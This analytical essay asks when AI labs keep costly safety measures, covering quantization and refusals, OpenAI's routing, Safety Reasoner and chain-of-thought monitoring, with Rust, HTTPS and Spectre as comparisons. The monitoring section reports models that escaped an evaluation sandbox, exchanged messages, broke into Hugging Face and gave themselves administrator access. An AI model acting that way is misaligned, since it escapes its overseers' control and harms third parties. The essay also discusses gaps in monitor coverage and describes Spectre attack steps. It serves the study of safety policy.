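Some developers train their models for low precision, which avoids the problem of rounding them later. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model, which anyone can download. Its method, quantization-aware training, uses rounded numbers during training so that the model learns to work despite the errors. According to Kimi's announcement, ordinary quantization often hurts reasoning models because they write so much. Moonshot therefore trained the largest part of the model for 4-bit use, which roughly doubled its speed, and reported every benchmark result at that precision. The file is 594 GB, compared with about 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. LMSYS (2026) published an open version of the training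 method in January, so other developers can use it.

If a developer runs its safety tests on the 4-bit model it releases, the tests cover the released version. But outside companies that host open-weight models may compress them again. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 already comes in a 4-bit format, and *Kimi K3 W4AFP8* documents an outside conversion to a different format and reports results on four accuracy benchmarks. In 2025, Willison noted that most AI labs leave quantization to the community and hosting companies, and that the same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it.

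Moonshot noticed this too and built a tool for checking hosts. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the tool's six tests. The first checks that the host enforces the right settings, and the others test how well the model reads text in images, answers questions about images, solves competition maths problems, calls software tools and writes code. The maths test is partly meant to catch damage from quantization. None of the six measures refusals. The full set takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers, or 240 chip-hours, which would cost $480 at $2 per chip-hour.

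Hosts' published checks have a similar gap. Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks* describes comparing levels of quantization by how much the output probabilities change and by scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Kaya's experiments suggest that such checks can miss a change in refusals. When rounding errors were half their real size, Llama 3.2 3B complied with jailbreaks at a rate 5.8 percentage points lower, but a measure of how well it predicted ordinary text barely changed. NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a model card for the version NVIDIA hosts, lists the testing data as "Undisclosed". Hosts may run safety tests privately, but there's little public sign that they routinely retest the version they serve.

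Cost is a poor reason not to test whether a cheaper copy has kept its safety training. If a reasoning model wrote 3,300 tokens for each of 400 test prompts, it would produce 1.32 million tokens. That would cost about $16 at Google's price for Gemini 3.1 Pro, $12 per million tokens. Testing the original model as well would double that, and paying a person or an AI to judge the answers would add to the bill.

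Testers have to run the same prompts on both versions and count changes in each direction. Of the 400 jailbreak prompts in Kaya's test, the 4-bit Llama copy refused 54 that the original had complied with and complied with 13 that the original had refused, a net increase of 41 refusals, or about 10% of the prompts. Some changes in individual answers don't indicate a change in overall safety, since even 8-bit copies in another test changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts without significantly changing the overall rate.

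Compression has eroded safety when a copy clearly complies with more harmful requests than its original in a test like this. That happened to the models with missing layers, to many copies below 4 bits, and to some made with AWQ or GPTQ. Nobody has published such a comparison for most of the compressed models that people use, so they may or may not be less safe than their originals. The loss is probably small at 8 bits with no further training.

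The gap may persist because customers complain when a tool call fails, but rarely when a model is too willing to help. A host also keeps the savings from compression, while somebody else may be harmed when the model answers a request it should have refused. Moonshot could close part of the gap by adding a refusal test to the tool it already uses to check its hosts.

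## When do labs keep paying for a costly safety measure, and when do they drop it?

A company that compresses a model may weaken its safety training without noticing, but developers also make deliberate choices about safety measures they know are expensive. Within about a year, OpenAI stopped sending some ChatGPT messages to a more expensive model, kept a content checker that used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches, and began monitoring what its most capable model does with tools.

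### What ChatGPT's router did

OpenAI introduced a router with GPT-5 in August 2025. It chose between a fast chat model, GPT-5 Instant, and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, depending on the conversation. Its main purpose was to give better answers to hard questions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes* describes complaints that the router was opaque and unreliable, and some users' suspicion that OpenAI was using it to steer costly requests towards cheaper models.

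The router may have saved OpenAI money on some customers, such as subscribers who had always picked a reasoning model. But most free users had never used one, and WIRED reported that the router raised the share who did from under 1% to 7%. If the share of messages sent to a reasoning model also rose from 1% to 7%, and a reasoning answer cost ten times as much as a quick one, the cost of serving free users would rise by about half.

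In September, OpenAI also began using the router for safety. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would soon go to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's tests had found that reasoning models apply safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. By September 28, OpenAI was testing this routing, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, that Willison (2025) reposted. The router chose a model for each message, so a user could get a different model for one reply and then return to the usual one.

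This part of the router needn't have cost much, because such messages are rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking and 0.03% suggest heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, together at most 0.09%. If a reasoning model costs ten times as much, routing all these messages to it adds 0.09% × 9, or about 0.8%, to serving costs. A detector sensitive enough to catch rare cases also raises false alarms, and nine false alarms for every real case would raise the added cost to about 8%, still far less than the rough 50% for the router as a whole. This part of the router is a real example of the concentrated safety tax that Gooen proposed.

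### A cheaper model takes over

About a week after Turley's statement, OpenAI stopped using the expensive model for users in distress. In early October it updated GPT-5 Instant, which it had retrained with advice from mental health experts, and began sending sensitive messages there instead. According to Digitpatrox's *OpenAI confirms GPT-5 is now better at handling mental and emotional distress*, this applied even to people using GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI said Instant now did just as well on these questions. In a post quoted by The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*, it also said it wanted users to get help "quickly".

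On December 11, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, its $5-a-month plan, and made GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note. OpenAI defended the change by saying that this model did as well on safety tests.

This can be checked against OpenAI's own scores. The table combines results from the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) and the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Each figure is the share of responses that stayed within OpenAI's policies, on conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI reported two self-harm scores for the GPT-5 models, so the table gives both.

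| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 46.6% | 94.4% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 81.2% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| Self-harm | 89.3%, 85.8% | 95.9%, 97.9% | 89.3%, 94.3% | 93.8% | 96.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.3% | 97.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 97.5% |

In September, routing to GPT-5 Thinking made sense because it beat Instant on every measure. By October, the retrained Instant was far better than Thinking on mental health and clearly better on emotional reliance, but still worse on self-harm. "Just as well" therefore understated Instant's performance on the first two and overstated it on self-harm.

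The scores mostly support the December defence on distress. GPT-5.2 Instant scored eight points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking on mental health and about two points lower on the other two tests. Small gaps like these may mean little, because OpenAI keeps revising the tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October, lists the August model at 50.7% on emotional reliance, while the November card lists the same model at 68.8%.

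The defence is wrong about jailbreaks, where GPT-5.2 Instant failed 12.2% of the time and GPT-5.2 Thinking 2.5%. Instant also scored lower than Thinking on hateful content (80.2% against 92.3%) and harassment (77.0% against 85.9%), and lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on both. OpenAI attributed some of the jailbreak failures to errors by the automated grader and said it would investigate the rest. These gaps probably matter less to the routing decision than they seem to, because OpenAI designed the safety routing for people in distress, and someone attempting a jailbreak could choose whichever model was easier to jailbreak.

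Free users may have lost more on ordinary medical questions. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 47.6% and GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 63.3%. They scored 17.2% and 42.0% on the hard version, but almost the same on a third version. A router built for quality could have sent a difficult question about symptoms to GPT-5.2 Thinking, even if nobody called that a safety measure.

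### Cost, speed or users' preferences?

In its headline, Gizmodo attributed the December change to cost, but WIRED also reported that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily use. People asking everyday questions may not want to wait for a model to reason. The router's effect is hard to separate from that of a new default model, which arrived at the same time and which some users found cold. Still, OpenAI removed the router three weeks before the deadline for its goal of 5% more daily users.

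Cost, speed and popularity all favoured removing the router, so the decision alone doesn't show which mattered most. Paying customers kept automatic switching in December, which is some evidence that cost was part of the reason for taking it away from people who pay little or nothing. But in March 2026 OpenAI moved the option into a settings menu for subscribers too, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI would have had little reason to make the router less prominent for paying customers if it had been popular and cost had been its only drawback.

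Safety routing on its own might well have survived this, because it probably cost little and OpenAI had strong reasons to want better responses to people in crisis. But OpenAI replaced it because retraining the cheap model worked better for most of these conversations and didn't add to the cost of each message. The November card still mentions routing to "specific safer models" as something OpenAI could use again if live data showed a problem.

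However, safety that depends on training can weaken with each new version of the model. Between October and December, the default model's mental health score went from 94.4% to 88.3% and then 99.5%, while its jailbreak score went from 85.0% to 97.6% and then 87.8%. Users' tastes also influence each version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant* presents the next default model as a response to complaints that GPT-5.2 Instant was preachy and refused too much, particularly on sensitive topics. The change may be an improvement, but this is also the sort of feedback that made GPT-4o sycophantic.

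### The Safety Reasoner

OpenAI kept paying for another measure that uses a reasoning model. Its Safety Reasoner reads a written policy and a piece of content, then reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. When the policy changes, staff can edit the text that the Safety Reasoner reads. An ordinary classifier would have to be retrained, because it infers the policy from thousands of labelled examples.

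This flexibility takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing in some recent launches, which OpenAI doesn't name. That adds up to 19% to the computing used for everything else, not far below the 23.7% overhead that Anthropic estimated for the first version of its filters. The tool checks images and videos step by step while OpenAI's generators make them, which may take much more work than checking text.

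For biology and self-harm, OpenAI limits the cost by running the Safety Reasoner only on content that small, fast classifiers have flagged. Sometimes it also runs the reasoner in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait, and intervenes afterwards if the reasoner finds a problem.

The announcement suggests that OpenAI uses less computing for safety checks after a launch. It often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns the real risks. Loosening a policy changes what the reasoner blocks, but it saves computing only if less content reaches the reasoner or each check takes less work. If half as much content reached the reasoner, its share of computing would drop from 16% to about 9%. The 16% is a peak, and outsiders can't tell whether the share has since fallen without a later figure for the same products.

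There is good reason to expect developers to replace safety reasoning models with classifiers over time. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform this kind of reasoning, and recommends the reasoning approach for new risks and for cases where examples are scarce. A developer could therefore use a reasoning model while a risk is new, collect examples, and then shift most of the work to a classifier. A similar change happened in distress routing, where a retrained chat model replaced the reasoning model.

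By September 2026, the Safety Reasoner's first stage had changed. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra uses topic classifiers, some of them based on the model's own activations. It first used activation-based classifiers with two GPT-5.6 models. A safety reasoner still checks whatever the classifiers flag, so the costly step has lasted at least a year, with cheaper filters in front of it.

### What the Hugging Face incident changed

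In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The models worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access but could reach an internal server for software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in that server to get online and leave messages for one another. Some then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for solutions to the test. An internal research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

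Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the models discussed in their messages. Models that could do more reasoning were more likely to join in.

OpenAI already had monitors reading chains of thought in many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because it used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

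Cost may not have kept the monitors off. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that the programme had concentrated on staff's use of coding agents rather than on research work. More computing also wouldn't have fixed everything, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed signs. One internal team saw a model using the message board and getting online in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was.

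Afterwards, OpenAI put significantly more computing into monitoring. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also reports that OpenAI is scrutinizing reasoning and tool use more closely.

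According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company also paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. These delays may have cost OpenAI more than the monitoring did, because each new model quickly loses its lead.

### Why monitor Astra's customers too?

When OpenAI released Astra in September, it extended the monitoring to customers. The monitor reads the model's reasoning, actions and conversation for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, for example by moving private data or deleting files. It runs alongside the model and can pause or end a conversation, but some harm may happen before it reacts. OpenAI says this covers all external use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no percentage. For some programmers' requests, the monitor can send an alert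 but can't connect the steps of a task or pause the task. Astra's reasoning, which the monitor reads, is also less informative than the previous model's.

OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards because of the incident and Astra's abilities. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy much like the one that led Anthropic to adopt its first filters, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI reasons that a model at that level could do serious damage even if no user wanted it to. The incident made that risk more concrete. Axios reports that an internal model from Astra's family had used a signing key left over from the other models' activity to give itself administrator access.

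The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna make it possible to separate, roughly, the effect of the incident from that of the Critical threshold. OpenAI released both models on September 22, after the incident, and rated them below Critical. It gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, which suggests that they don't have Astra's new external monitoring. If the incident alone had prompted that monitoring, GPT-6 Sol should have been an obvious model to include, since its predecessor took part in the break-in. So the threshold probably determined which customers' traffic OpenAI monitors, while the incident did more to widen monitoring inside the company. Cost may have mattered too, because the same monitor would make up a larger share of the cost of serving a cheaper model.

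### Law, lawsuits and customers

A company can rewrite the thresholds it sets for itself, though law makes that somewhat harder. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. That gives OpenAI a legal reason to keep a safeguard its framework calls for. But the Act leaves the choice of safeguards largely to the developer. OpenAI attributes Astra's monitoring to the model's abilities and the incident, so the law seems to be a supporting reason at most.

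Lawsuits probably did more for people in distress. The parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI in August 2025, a week before it announced safety routing. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denied responsibility but promised better responses to users in crisis. The timing suggests that the suit mattered, although OpenAI had already been working with doctors on the problem before the suit. A lawsuit pressures a company to get better results but lets it choose the cheapest way to do so. That may be why OpenAI kept improving its handling of distress while dropping the expensive model.

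OpenAI has also taken on extra serving costs where training the chat model wasn't enough. Warning signs can be spread over several conversations that each look harmless. In a later update, OpenAI describes safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier warning signs. A separate safety-reasoning model writes them and ChatGPT consults them in rare, high-risk situations. The summaries are narrow in scope and temporary, which keeps the cost down.

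There is less evidence about customers. Businesses that use Astra can have alerts about possible misbehaviour sent to their own security teams, so the monitoring is partly a product feature. Discord and other companies helped to test the public version of the Safety Reasoner, which suggests some demand for that kind of tool. Neither fact shows that customers would pay 16% more for it. For the router, OpenAI had direct evidence of what users did, and that evidence favoured removing it.

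### How long will the spending last?

One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took about 200,000 chip-hours, or roughly $400,000 at $2 per chip-hour. OpenAI pays for that once, but it pays for monitoring with every request, so it has more to save by cutting monitoring as traffic grows.

OpenAI began monitoring Astra's customers only in September 2026, so nobody can tell yet whether that spending will last. The company could make the monitoring cheaper with a cascade, as Anthropic did with its filters. It could also monitor fewer tasks, but that would recreate the gap in coverage that let the July incident go unnoticed.

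| Measure | Cost | Main reasons for adoption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing hard questions to a reasoning model | Reasoning use rose from under 1% to 7% of free users | Better answers | Ended for free and Go users in December 2025; moved to a settings menu for subscribers in March 2026 |
| Routing distress to a reasoning model | Perhaps 1% to 8% of the bill, on the assumptions above | Safer responses, probably lawsuits | Replaced by a retrained cheap model in October 2025 |
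| Safety Reasoner | Up to 16% of total computing in some launches | Policies that staff can change quickly | Still in use in September 2026, behind cheaper filters |
| Monitoring of internal training and evaluations | "Significantly more" computing, no figure | Hugging Face incident | Required for models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
| Monitoring of customers' tool use with Astra | "Significant", no figure | Critical cybersecurity threshold, Hugging Face incident | In use since September 2026; apparently not extended to GPT-6 Sol and Luna |

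## What does the longer record in computer security show?

Most AI safety measures are too new for anyone to tell whether they will last. Computer security has longer records, including some good measurements of what protections cost. Three cases are especially useful: a safer programming language in Android, encryption on the web, and defences against a processor flaw called Spectre.

### Rust in Android

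Much of Android, Google's operating system for phones, is written in C and C++, languages that leave the programmer to manage memory and so allow memory-safety bugs. In one such bug, a program sets aside 100 bytes for a file name but doesn't check the length of the name it receives. If an attacker sends a name of 120 bytes, the last 20 overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may let the attacker take over the program. In another common bug, a program keeps using memory after releasing it for other uses.

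Rust gives programmers similar control over the machine, but its compiler, the tool that turns code into a working program, rejects code that might use released memory. Rust programs also check lengths as they run, and stop instead of writing past the end of a block of memory. Programmers can bypass some of these rules in sections marked "unsafe", which make up about 4% of the Rust code.

Google focused on writing new code in Rust. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that memory-safety bugs fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time in 2025, compared with an industry norm of 70%. The number of these bugs also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to Google's counts reported by The Hacker News (2025).

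Rust also saved work. Compared with C++ changes of similar size, Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back (withdrew) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. The comparison covers only Google's own Android developers, many of whom write both languages. But the work was not assigned at random, and some of the gap may exist because the C++ changes were to older, more tangled parts of the system.

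Google had found one memory-safety bug in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code. The Rust rate is the least reliable figure here because it is based on a single bug and people have had less time to find bugs in newer code. But even if another 50 bugs remained undiscovered, the rate would be about 10 per million, a hundredth of the C and C++ rate.

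Google adopted Rust for security, and Vander Stoep calls its effect on the speed of development "the biggest surprise". Faster development therefore can't explain the original decision, though it probably helped Rust spread. In the first three quarters of 2025, Google's developers added slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++ to Android. The speed also seems hard to separate from the safety. When the compiler catches a bug, reviewers don't have to find it and it can't force a rollback later, so a team that went back to C++ would probably lose both benefits.

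But success with Rust could put other protections at risk. Vander Stoep suggests that safer code might eventually let Google reclaim some of the performance it gave up for security. One of Android's older protections, a memory manager called Scudo, made the single Rust bug impossible to exploit.

### How the web became encrypted

HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website, so that someone on the same network can't read or alter it. It also checks that the browser has reached the right site. Netscape introduced it in about 1994, but two decades later most browsing still didn't use it. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS accounted for 30–45% of page visits in Chrome in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020, depending on the type of device.

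By 2015, encryption already required negligible computing power. The main burden was the certificate, a digital document that proves a site's identity. According to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year for a basic certificate. Administrators often needed over an hour to install it and had to repeat the job every year or so. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service that opened to the public in December 2015, made certificates free and automated the work. By January 2019 it had issued 538 million of them.

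Lower cost probably didn't cause most of the growth in encrypted traffic, because Let's Encrypt protected many sites but little traffic. In 2019, about 58% of the active domain names with certificates used Let's Encrypt, but it accounted for under 4% of new secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version. Big sites could already afford certificates. Of the sites that had stayed in the top million since 2015 and now used Let's Encrypt, 75% had previously bought certificates elsewhere, so they were switching to a cheaper supplier rather than adopting encryption for the first time.

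Those figures somewhat understate the effect of lower costs, because Let's Encrypt wasn't the only free option. Security researcher Troy Hunt, cited in Slashdot's *HTTPS Adoption Has Reached the Tipping Point*, also credited Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other sites, with making encryption free and easy.

In *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues likewise explain adoption differently for large and small sites. Among 100 top sites, the share using HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44% in the year to February 2017. They attribute this to public demand and to browser features that worked only over HTTPS, such as Service Workers, which let a site keep working offline. Among about a million sites, the share that supported HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40% in ten months. They attribute this to Let's Encrypt and to publishing platforms that set up encryption for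 their customers.

Browsers also supported HTTP/2, a faster way of loading pages, only over encrypted connections. Encryption didn't make HTTP/2 fast, but sites had to encrypt their connections to use it. One critic of negative alignment taxes described this kind of bundling, and it worked here because no site could undo it alone. Some sites did benefit from encryption directly. Scott Helme quotes YouTube's engineers, who found that encryption virtually eliminated many types of streaming errors by preventing tampering with the video in transit.

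Browser makers and governments also applied pressure. Google's search engine slightly favoured encrypted sites, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who typed passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. The White House ordered federal sites to switch to encrypted connections. 18F (2017), a technology office inside the US government, found that this order produced significant adoption and that the government had overtaken the private sector. Private companies could also get free certificates, so the government's lead is good evidence that the order, and not just the lower cost, increased adoption.

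Adoption levelled off after 2020 even though certificates for public sites stayed free and easy to get, which is more evidence that low cost wasn't enough. Thompson and colleagues write that many of the organisations responsible for the remaining unencrypted traffic wouldn't have found switching especially hard but hadn't given it attention. Visitors bear most of the risk from an unencrypted site, so its owner may gain almost nothing by switching. Under the adoption condition, even a small amount of engineering work can outweigh that gain.

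Google eventually changed the default. *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced in October that Chrome now asks all users for permission before it opens an unencrypted connection, unless they turn the setting off. The older "Not Secure" label appeared only after the connection had exposed the user. Google could make this the default because so few unencrypted sites were left. In a trial covering public sites, the median user saw less than one warning a week.

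Browser makers can also create work for sites that already use encryption. *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (December 2026) announces Google's plan for Chrome to stop trusting certificate issuers' P-256 keys, a widely used type, from March 15, 2027. Any site that depends on one of these keys will need a new certificate, or Chrome will show its visitors a full-page warning.

### Why protection against Spectre slows a computer

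Modern processors save time by predicting the result of a program's check and continuing before the check finishes. If the prediction is wrong, the processor undoes the work, but the data it fetched stays in its cache, a small, fast memory. Spectre, an attack that researchers discovered in 2017, uses this leftover data to steal information.

An attacker first makes a program run the same check many times on valid requests, so that the processor comes to predict that the next one will be valid. The attacker then sends an out-of-bounds request. Before the check finishes, the processor reads a secret byte, say 65, and uses it to choose a position in a second table, such as 65 × 256 = 16,640. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but the data it loaded from that position stays in the cache. The attacker then times how long each of the 256 possible positions takes to load. The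 one already in the cache loads fastest, and the attacker can work out the secret byte from its position.

Protections make the processor wait for the check, or clear what its guessing left behind whenever it switches between programs that shouldn't share data. Both lose some of the time saved by guessing, so a computer is usually faster without the protection.

The slowdown from security protections depends on the task. *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks* (Behrens, 2022) measured protections against Spectre and related attacks on eight processors. On tasks that constantly call the operating system, the protections slowed older Intel processors by over 30% but the newest by under 3%, because newer hardware avoids several of the flaws. On a browser benchmark, the slowdown stayed between 15% and 25%, because even the newest processors were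 still vulnerable to the attacks relevant to browsers. Long calculations inside a single program barely slowed down.

One security protection in Linux also made some tasks faster. Linux used to leave one program's decimal numbers in the processor until another program needed the space. It now saves and reloads them every time it switches programs, which stops them from leaking to another program. On modern processors this is often faster than the old method, so nobody has a performance reason to reverse the change.

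### Which protections did people turn off?

Linux never turned on, for everyone, some of the protections that slow computers the most. Completely preventing one group of attacks on certain processors would mean disabling hyperthreading, which lets two tasks share a processor core. Linux leaves hyperthreading on because its developers judged the risk acceptable given the speed that would be lost without it. Another protection that greatly slows programs was on only for some with extra security restrictions, including Firefox. Linux stopped enabling it automatically for those programs in January 2022.

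Google turned off a protection in Chrome after building a different one. *Untrusted code mitigations*, part of the documentation for Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8, reports that the engine's Spectre protections slow heavy calculations by up to 15%. They are off by default where the browser is expected to run different sites in separate processes. This approach, called Site Isolation, makes it harder for an attack to reach another site's data. Speed was one reason for the change. Another, according to *A year with Spectre* (2019), was that the engine's developers had concluded that blocking every leak in software was infeasible. Google (2018) reported that Site Isolation used 10% to 13% more memory, but still enabled it for 99% of Chrome's desktop users.

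In the clearest case of removing a protection for speed, Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, agreed with Intel in 2025 to drop Spectre protections from the software that runs general calculations on Intel's graphics chips. McKee (2025), a Canonical engineer, recorded the change as "Disable GPU Spectre mitigations". According to the bug report, which Fudzilla quotes, the change would improve performance by up to 20%, and both companies' security teams had approved it and knew of no exploits. At that maximum, the protection's overhead would be nearly as large as the 23.7% that Anthropic's first filters added to serving costs.

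Intel and Canonical argued that the kernel, the core of the operating system, already protected against Spectre. They concluded that the extra protections in Intel's graphics software "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Anyone running a modified kernel without its Spectre protections would get a warning. In Schneier on Security's *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier agreed with the decision to disable the extra protections. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* and Fudzilla's account together show that Intel had already been distributing its own copies of the software without them, so Ubuntu's version had been slower than one anyone could download.

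The decision seems reasonable, since the main defence stayed in place. But a lack of known exploits is weak evidence that a protection is unnecessary, because attackers have little reason to develop an attack that the protection would block. A protection judged sufficient can also turn out not to be. VMware describes how a Spectre fix called retpoline was an alternative to one that reduced performance more, until researchers showed in 2022 that retpoline wasn't completely secure.

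### What made a protection last?

| Measure | Did the protection itself save anything? | Was there a cheaper unsafe option? | Who set the default? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rust in Android | Yes, in reviews and rollbacks | Apparently not for much new code | Google, for its own code | Overtook C++ in net new code in 2025 |
| HTTPS | Sometimes, but most benefits came from browser features tied to it | Yes, though browsers made it less attractive | Browser makers and hosting companies | 95% to 99% of page visits by about 2020 |
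| Site Isolation | No, it used 10% to 13% more memory | Yes | Google | On for 99% of Chrome's desktop users in 2018 |
| Spectre protections for Intel graphics computing | No | Yes, up to 20% faster | Canonical, with Intel | Removed in 2025 |

Rust best supports the idea that savings make safety last, because it saves work largely by preventing bugs. HTTPS lasted instead because browser makers controlled its most attractive benefits and offered them only with encryption, even though those benefits could have existed without it.

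Site Isolation and the graphics protections both added overhead and brought no savings, so overhead alone can't explain why Google kept Site Isolation while Canonical removed the graphics protections. Google regarded Site Isolation as its main defence in the browser, while Canonical thought the graphics protections were a second layer. A protection that adds overhead can therefore last if whoever sets the default thinks it is necessary, but it may be reconsidered whenever that belief weakens.

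Browser makers tied HTTPS to other features that websites wanted. Readable chains of thought similarly came with better answers, but if a new design gets those answers without readable reasoning, no outside company is in a position to keep the two tied together.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Through Chrome, Google can push millions of websites to change because the sites need Chrome's users. No company has similar power over AI developers. Each developer usually sets the defaults for its own models, and customers can reach those models directly. A cloud company that sells models from several developers could require them all to adopt a safety measure, but customers could often buy the same models elsewhere.

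Software protections are also easier to check. A Rust compiler applies the same rules to every new program, and a browser can test whether a connection is encrypted. A model's refusals are tendencies that can change with further training or even with rounding errors. An AI company that keeps the same safety method still has to check whether it works on each new model.

Canonical could also name the protection that made the graphics-layer protection redundant. An AI developer that drops chain-of-thought monitoring because it has activation probes would have much less evidence for a similar argument, since nobody has shown that probes catch everything that someone reading the reasoning would catch.

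The costs differ as well. HTTPS needed almost no extra computing once a site had a certificate, and Rust's savings are in programmers' time. Many AI safety measures need computing for every request, so the fixes for Spectre are the closest comparison on cost. Their worst slowdowns on operating-system tasks shrank when manufacturers changed the hardware, and AI filters have similarly become cheaper to run. But a more capable model can make its own reasoning harder to monitor, which new hardware will not fix.
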